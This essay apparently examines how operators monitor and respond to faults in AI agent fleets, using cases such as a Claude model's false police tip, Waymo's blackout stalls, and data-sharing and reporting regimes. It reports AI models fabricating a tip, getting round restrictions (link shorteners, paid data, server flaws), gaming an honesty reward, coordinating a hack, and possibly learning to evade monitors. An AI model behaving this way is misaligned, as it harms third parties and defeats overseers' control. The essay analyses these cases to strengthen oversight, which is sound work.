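The wide search was looking for serious break-ins. Nineteen days after Anthropic published the results, it came across a different kind of harm.

Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

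Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to the police statement in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The detection delay was therefore 72 days. The police say Anthropic notified them on 7 October, but a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. The only control that worked that day was the spam check, which Anthropic didn't run and which wasn't meant to detect AI agents.

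A statistical monitor would have had trouble with this session, because many web agents routinely fill in one form on one page. A rule would have been more useful. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal details and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. If the software had held every submission to an outside website until somebody approved it, the tip would not have gone out, however normal the session looked.

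Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with three other kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, reaching data that required a fee or access token, and using link shorteners to get around limits on a web tool. The company says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the tip, although the impact was small largely by luck, because a detective could have spent days on a false lead.

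### Tools for sorting alerts

*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Agent Anomaly Detection, a two-stage monitor for agents that Google began offering in September 2026. The monitor first runs a lightweight statistical check on all traffic. A language model then reads the unusual sessions in depth. Each finding comes with a severity level, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions, and appears alongside the company's other security alerts.

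Her example is an agent that lists a shop's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. It causes no errors and breaks no explicit rule, but the pattern of calls is unusual. Whether it matters depends on who is asking and why, which a count of tool calls can't show, so it is sensible to use statistics to flag the session and a language model to read it. The weakness is that the language model never reads sessions not flagged as unusual, and the Philadelphia session might well have been one of those.

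The product is still in private preview, so there is little outside evidence of its accuracy. It analyses only the agents that customers enrol, and it doesn't discover agents whose logging fails to meet its requirements. Google plans to let customers write their own detectors in ordinary language and try them on past traffic. This could be very useful, because customers would learn roughly how many alerts a new rule would produce before anyone had to answer them.

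**Sorting by severity** is another way to protect reviewers' time. In Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, the levels come from a US military safety standard:

| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole process is compromised | Stop automated work and escalate |
| 2 | Results are materially wrong | A person reviews before anyone relies on them |
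| 3 | Results are degraded but usable | Check samples periodically |
| 4 | Little effect | Handle automatically or defer |

Boston and colleagues tested this on an AI system that checks accounts for fictional companies. They ran it 220 times, and their monitors produced 10,453 findings. The sorting rules sent 243 of them, about one in 43, to people.

The reduction is less impressive on inspection. The system treated every document as an invoice, and this known defect accounted for 10,057 findings. Grouping findings by cause would have turned those into one repair job. Of the 243 findings that went to people, 220 arose because the test software counted hidden files as missing documents. The other 23 all came from a single monitor that could assign level 2.

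The researchers had also planted an error in 100 sets of documents, and the monitors responded no differently to those than to clean ones. The sorting therefore saved reviewers a lot of reading but didn't help them find any of the planted errors. Boston and colleagues reasonably conclude that faults affecting every run should be fixed first, because they hide the rest. They did find such faults, but on a test system whose defects they already knew about.

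### Acting before anyone has checked

Earthquake warnings leave no time for review, so Bay Area Rapid Transit, the rail system around San Francisco, uses ShakeAlert's warnings to slow its trains automatically. A train braking from 110 km/h at 1 m/s² takes about 31 seconds to stop. With ten seconds' warning, it is still moving at 74 km/h when the shaking arrives, but it has lost more than half of its kinetic energy. Waiting for a controller to confirm the warning would use up most of those ten seconds.

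If the warning is false, the passengers only arrive a few minutes late, so it makes sense to brake even when the warning has a good chance of being wrong.

Adaptive traffic signals also act on sensor readings continuously and without human approval. In a 2012 trial at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reported that such signals cut travel times by about 25% and waiting times by about 40%. A poor timing choice delays a few drivers by seconds, and the signals can correct it in the next cycle because the sensors can still count the waiting cars.

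The same reasoning gives a rule for automatic responses. Let $p$ be the probability that an alert is correct, $H$ the harm that a correct response prevents and $C$ the cost of responding to a false alert. Acting is worthwhile when $pH$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose a monitor flags a $500 refund as possibly fraudulent. Holding the refund for an hour costs about $1 in annoyance if it is legitimate and saves $500 if it is not, so a hold is worthwhile when the probability $p$ that the alert is right is above 0.2%. Alerts that are right 9% of the time are well above that threshold, but 0.1% is too low. Stopping the whole fleet requires $p$ to be above 40% if a wrong stop costs $200,000 in lost work and a right one prevents $300,000 of harm, so a person should review the alert first. In the meantime, the software can hold the suspicious refunds.

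Delaying an action is often the best thing an operator of AI agents can do. Seismologists can't delay an earthquake, but a payment or a tip to the police can usually wait.

### Responses in an AI fleet

The main responses differ in how much they stop and in what they leave behind:

| Response | Cost if the alert is false | What remains if the alert is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action | One task fails or waits | The agent may try another route |
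| Limit permissions | Every task that needs the permission stops | Harm that doesn't need the permission |
| Pause agents | All of their work stops | Whatever they did before the pause |
| Roll back to an old version | Improvements in the new version are lost | Actions that the new version has already taken |
| Wait for human review | The reviewer's time | Harm that continues during the review |

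Anthropic used most of these responses in 2026. After the July disclosures, it built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags either one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This combines a fast automatic response with a slow human one, and a false alert interrupts only one test run.

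The company also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In October, after finding the false tip and similar cases, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Turning off access would be far more disruptive for a business whose agents need the web to do their jobs.

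**Rollback** worked well in training. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding too many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic restored a version from three days earlier, changed the training environments and resumed training. It lost only those three days, because nobody was using the model yet.

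Rolling back a deployed agent doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025, and that didn't retract the advice users had already received. An operator can reinstall last week's agent in minutes and still have a week of wrong refunds to trace and correct. If nobody can undo an action, it has to be checked before the agent takes it.

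Unlike a train whose brakes come on, a blocked agent may look for another way to keep going. Anthropic calls most of the behaviours in its October report "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. The link shorteners are an example, since they got around a control on the web tool. If an operator blocks a tool but leaves the agent running with the same goal, its next attempt may be somewhere the monitor doesn't cover. That is a good reason to end the task as well, as Anthropic's classifier does.

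Training can make this worse. If a monitor sometimes stops a model during training, the model may learn to evade the monitor and keep the bad behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the training version of its classifier to avoid rewarding evasion.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Human review, the seemingly safe choice in the table, depends on a person being free. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go.

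Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut also caused a spike in requests for confirmation. A backlog built up, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

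In figures from later hearings, The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages there. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) explains that a stoppage is a stop of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 cars stalled, but Waymo's figure counts stoppages, about two for each car that entered the area.

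Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. That should have been enough on average, because even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation, each assistant would have received one request every six or seven minutes if the requests had been spread evenly over 11 hours. So either many requests arrived close together, or they took a long time to answer, or many of the 70 assistants were off duty or busy with other cities. Waymo's account suggests the first explanation, since its representative said at the hearing that the cars had coped well at first and that requests overloaded the system as the blackout went on into the evening.

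A simplified example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars each have a 1% chance of needing help in any minute, independently of one another, and each request takes an assistant one minute. About eight requests arrive per minute, with a standard deviation of 2.8, so 17 assistants would almost always be enough. Then a power cut affects all the cars at once and raises the chance to 5%. The 17 assistants were enough only for independent faults, and they can't keep up with 40 requests per minute. After five minutes, about 100 cars are standing in the road.

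The response then made conditions worse, because waiting cars blocked other traffic, including other Waymo cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard if remote assistance handles each car separately. If remote assistance answers requests in the order they arrive, it might well start with a car that has no room to move.

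City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers on the hotline, so the city's way of reporting blocked roads was slowest when the most roads were blocked.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". SFCTA counts at least three. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars in person at least 63 times.

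Waymo eventually paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It hadn't done this sooner partly because its rule was to get passengers to their destinations, and partly because the power company's estimates for restoring electricity were too optimistic. An earlier pause looks right in hindsight, but Waymo knew at the time that pausing would strand passengers, and the problem might have been over within the hour.

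Waymo's main technical fix is an update that tells every car when there is a regional power cut, so that it can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This replaces hundreds of nearly identical questions with one answer, much as grouping 10,057 findings by cause leaves one repair job. But the cars then all rely on the same outage information. If the power comes back in one district and that information is out of date, every car there could act on the same mistake. Waymo also told the hearing that it had set up a way to rank problems by priority and was giving its hotline staff more training.

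Companies whose agents ask for approval should expect the same kind of surge. Suppose a supplier's system fails and 2,000 purchasing agents all ask a person at once whether to order elsewhere. At five minutes each, the requests would take about 167 hours to review. If the software groups them by cause, a manager can make one decision for all the routine orders and review the expensive ones separately.

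The operator also has to decide in advance what an agent does while an alert goes unanswered. For a car, pulling over was a better default than stopping in a junction. A purchasing agent can usually wait, but not if it has reserved the last of the stock or already told the customer the order is on its way.

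## Privacy and the sharing of monitoring data between operators

An AI operator often sees only part of a fault because other companies run the same model or tool, whereas Waymo could count its own stalled cars. National weather services have a similar problem because storms cross borders, so they pool their observations. Pooling would be harder for AI companies, partly because their telemetry includes what people have typed.

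### How countries pool weather observations

In October 2021 the WMO's members replaced several older agreements with a single data policy (WMO, 2021). Under it, members "shall" provide core data, the minimum needed to monitor and predict the weather and related conditions, free of charge and without restrictions. They "should" also provide a second tier of recommended data, but may attach conditions to its use, such as a licence.

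The duty is weaker than "shall" suggests, because the resolution recognises that governments may choose how and how far they share data once they have done their utmost to comply. In its answers to members' questions, WMO (2021) adds that the policy has no implementation deadline and calls members' existing practice "highly inconsistent".

States contribute mainly because they get better forecasts in return. A global forecast starts from an estimate of the weather everywhere at one moment, which WMO compares to a jigsaw of 1,000 pieces, with 200 in Russia, 100 in the United States and one or two in Singapore. No country can produce that estimate alone. A country could still withhold its own data while using everyone else's, and the resolution warns that the exchange can't survive unless countries reciprocate.

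Many countries that fail to contribute data lack the money to do so. Since 2023 all members have had to share a minimum set of readings, known as the Global Basic Observing Network. Repnik, of the Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), a UN fund that pays for weather stations, writes that the least developed countries and small island states, which make up more than a third of all countries, share only about 10% of what the rules require. In the Pacific, 40 climate stations delivered 246 of the 480 monthly reports expected between April 2025 and March 2026, or 51%, according to GCOS (2026), the global climate observing programme. More than 100 countries have asked for SOFF's support, and SOFF (2026) says it needs another $150 million by 2027.

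Pooling also needs a common way to send data. WMO's *WIS2 Overview* describes a system in which each publisher runs its own server and sends a short notice when new data is ready. Shared "brokers" repeat the notices, and users download what they want. The system began operating in January 2025, but WMO expects only 90% of members to have moved to it by 2030 and plans to close the old network in 2033, according to its *WIS2 Operational Newsletter*. Until then, gateways copy data in both directions between the old and new systems so that no centre has to run both (WMO, *Operational Readiness of WIS 2.0 Gateways*, 2025). The full change is therefore planned to take eight years, even though members already use the same units of measurement.

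### The nuclear-test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 created a monitoring network for states that don't trust one another. The treaty provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Some stations measure vibrations in the ground or sound waves in the sea and air, while others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where software combines the detections into lists of possible events within hours. Analysts correct these lists and issue a shared bulletin.

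Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, every participating state can have the raw monitoring data as well as the International Data Centre's bulletin. Stations sign their data digitally so that anyone can detect later tampering. The centre doesn't rule on whether an event was a nuclear test, because the treaty leaves that judgement to the states. Governments that would not accept one another's conclusions can therefore still use the same measurements.

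Countries have a strong incentive to share data because their own stations can't reliably detect a small nuclear test on the other side of the world. More than 20 of the network's seismic stations detected North Korea's first test in October 2006, and two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon consistent with the explosion. Money is less of an obstacle than in the weather network, since the treaty organisation covers the running costs of 201 of the 321 stations.

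The network still depends on each host to keep sending data. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation, and within days four Russian radiation-monitoring stations stopped transmitting. Their operators reported communication problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary in any case, because the treaty hasn't entered into force. At least two of the stations later resumed transmitting and began sending the missing data. The communication problems may have been genuine, but an owner who wanted to hide something could have stopped the data and given the same explanation.

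### Who holds AI telemetry

An AI company has even more control over the evidence, because nobody else has a sensor nearby. A bank's agent might run on one company's model, another company's servers and a third company's software, and each would see something different:

| Organisation | What it can usually see | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Traffic through its own servers, as far as contracts allow | What happened to the bank's customer |
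| Server company | Load, errors and response times | What the agent was trying to do |
| Agent software company | Prompts and tool calls | Unannounced changes to the model |
| Bank | Complaints and final outcomes | The same fault at other banks |

The NIST survey of AI monitoring by Rao and colleagues describes this division too. It cites research showing that developers, hosts and providers have only partial information, and that a developer may not know how its model is being used unless the deployer tells it. Victims have even less information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unapproved message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own logs could show an intrusion, but not the agents' reasoning.

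Some barriers to sharing are legal. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't pass on without consent, and companies have often promised business customers not to share information. Others are practical. Rao and colleagues report that existing incident databases each use their own criteria, that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and that people don't know whether to report a model's behaviour to the same place as an ordinary security flaw.

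Workshop participants also saw little incentive for companies to report failures. A weather service gets a better forecast by sharing its readings, but a company that shares its agents' failures may be sued, while its competitors benefit from the warning without having to share anything. To encourage reporting, an exchange could send its detailed bulletins only to contributors, but this would exclude small companies that lack the staff to take part and might need the warnings most.

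### What operators could share without raw logs

Companies can learn a lot by sharing only counts. Suppose a fault harms one session in 100,000, and 50 companies each run 20,000 sessions a day on the same model. Each company expects 0.2 cases a day, and together they expect 10. If a model update then triples the rate, the chance that any one company sees a case on a given day rises from 18% to 45%, a change few would notice. The expected pooled count rises from 10 to 30, an increase of 6.3 standard deviations.

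This works only if all 50 companies count the same thing and report their total number of sessions. Without the totals, a rise might mean only that people are using the model more.

Even a count can expose somebody. If a small clinic reports one case of an agent giving dangerous advice about a rare illness, its staff may know who the patient was. Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise. It requires that

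$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are sets of logs that differ by one session, $M$ is the published result and $S$ is any set of possible results. A small $\varepsilon$ means that one session hardly affects what anyone can learn. For a count, a standard method adds noise with variance $2/\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the pooled example becomes:

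| Who adds the noise | Standard deviation of the total | Rise, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| A trusted centre, once | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Each of the 50 companies | 10.5 | 1.9 |

A trusted centre therefore lets operators protect privacy with much less loss of detection performance. Without one, a cumulative-sum test could still detect the change in about four days, but each daily count shared would weaken the privacy protection, because someone can average out the noise across counts.

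Fixed probes avoid most of this trouble, since they contain no customer text. If 20 companies sent the same probe to one model and all saw a change on the same day, the cause would probably be the model's provider. If only one saw it, that company should check its own route to the model. The WMO compares four forecasting centres for the same reason. The group would have to keep some of its probes secret, because a provider that knew them all could handle them differently from other requests.

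Companies could also share logs from their own tests, which needn't involve customers. Anthropic has published the full transcript of its worst 2026 break-in, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, so that outside researchers can analyse it. Incident reports fall between test logs and customer logs in privacy risk. A short one could give the model version, tool, time and symptom without quoting anyone, but Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity may be enough to identify its user.

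### Reporting duties in Europe and California

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Providers generally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, but only 10 days for a death and two for an infrastructure disruption.

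Both articles cover only high-risk systems, so in practice they depend on when the Act's high-risk rules start. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026):

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
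| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term "critical safety incident" covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if somebody dies or is injured, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in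 a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The largest developers must also send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would probably fall outside both laws' definitions, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. A high threshold keeps the authorities from receiving more reports than they can handle, but they also learn little about the small failures that might come before a large one.

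A weather station reports even when nothing is happening, so a gap in its reports is a sign of trouble. Under an incident-reporting law, a lack of reports could mean that there were no incidents, that nobody noticed them or that nobody reported them. Article 72 comes closer to continuous monitoring, but the data stays with the provider unless an authority asks for it. Neither law creates a centre like the one in Vienna, to which every company would routinely send readings.

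### METR's access to Anthropic

An outside inspector can see records that a company wouldn't publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried several forms of outside inspection. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running outside the company's control, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop. The report is the nearest thing so far to pooled AI monitoring because one body compared four companies, but it covered a couple of months and wasn't continuous.

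Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the break-ins of 2026. The agreement gives METR transcripts from both during and outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks and can be extended. Before the investigation began, collecting files for METR led Anthropic to the transcripts its first search had missed.

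In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

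This is a clear improvement on the terms for an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers had to take the underlying evidence on trust.

Narrow redaction categories can still cover most of the important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research,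 which is commercially sensitive, so an investigation of a break-in might need fewer redactions. Readers still can't check METR's conclusions against the raw data, as governments can with the Vienna centre's.

### The Toronto waterfront

City residents can't negotiate the terms of access to data collected by a sensor on their street. In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public agency, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a new district at Quayside, a 12-acre site (about five hectares). The company proposed sensors that would track how people used streets, buildings and public spaces, partly to manage traffic, energy and waste.

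Residents and civil liberties groups objected that people can't meaningfully consent to sensors in a public square. Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's former privacy commissioner, was advising Sidewalk Labs and wanted every sensor to strip out identifying details as soon as it collected them. She resigned in October 2018 after learning that Sidewalk Labs wouldn't require other companies in the district to do this. The company proposed an independent trust to approve data collection, but critics saw it as a private substitute for public regulation. In April 2019 the Canadian Civil Liberties Association went to court to stop the project.

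That October, Sidewalk Labs gave up the trust and accepted oversight under existing privacy law. It also dropped its plan to extend the project to about 190 acres. In May 2020 it abandoned Quayside, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. The resistance had changed the project, but it isn't clear that it caused the cancellation.

Cavoukian's condition is useful for AI fleets. If software removes a detail before anyone stores it, no later change of policy, owner or government can bring it back, but investigators can't recover it either.

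### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic's Clio applies a version of this idea to chatbot conversations. Tamkin and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and extracts features such as its language and a short summary of the topic, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups those with similar meanings.
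3. Another model gives each group a title and description, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for anything identifying.
5. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from "programming" to more specific topics without seeing a conversation.

In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is good enough for a broad picture of use but less reassuring for rare topics. If the 6% of misplaced conversations were spread evenly over 20 topics, each topic would receive 0.3% of all conversations by mistake, so a topic that really made up 0.1% would consist mostly of misplaced conversations.

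Anthropic has also used Clio to find a network of accounts that was using Claude to write spam for search engines. Each conversation looked acceptable alone, but together they showed coordinated abuse. For safety work like this, Anthropic lets authorised staff trace a group of conversations back to the accounts involved, so the privacy protection depends partly on who is using the tool and why.

Anthropic later used Clio to match more than four million conversations to a US government list of nearly 20,000 work tasks (Handa et al., 2025, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*). A fixed list makes it easier to compare months. Clio's own groups can change each time it runs, so a topic may seem to grow because Clio has drawn its boundaries differently.

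Minimum group sizes hide the cases that an operator monitoring for serious harm would look for. If ten of a million sessions are harmful and Clio drops groups of fewer than 100 users, those ten can never form their own group and will be hidden in larger ones. Hodoscope, the tool that compares groups of agents' actions, also starts with summaries and embeddings, but then shows a person the actual actions. Clio's analysts normally can't see the sessions themselves. Clio's developers call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity, according to Rao and colleagues, and also acknowledge that Clio can't determine for certain what a user intended.

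### How much monitoring to allow

The strongest reason for wider monitoring is that some faults are invisible to any company looking only at its own data, as in the example of the 50 companies. A customer who receives one wrong refusal can't tell whether thousands of others did too, and the company that could find out may prefer not to. Monitoring also matters to people outside the conversation, such as the victim of a fraud, who never agreed to the privacy settings of the agent that helped commit it. Strict limits on access also make faults harder to diagnose, as Anthropic's engineers found in 2025 when they couldn't read many of the conversations that might have explained Claude's faults.

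One objection to sharing monitoring data is that people tell AI systems about illness, debt and trouble at work, sometimes in apps designed for therapy. Most alerts about rare harms are false, so reviewers would mostly read harmless conversations. People may also stop asking questions if they expect a stranger to read them. A shared store of logs would attract thieves, and a government could later use it to look for people instead of faults, without installing any new sensors. The work would also burden small companies most, much as the weather network's rules burden poor countries most.

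Most of these objections apply to conversations and barely to probe results, so it seems reasonable to share probe results routinely and noisy counts through a trusted centre. Reviewers could open customers' conversations only with specific evidence of harm, and there would be a record of who had read what. This system would still miss a rare harm that changed no probe results and barely changed the counts, and people would have to decide whether finding it justified letting someone read all the other conversations.
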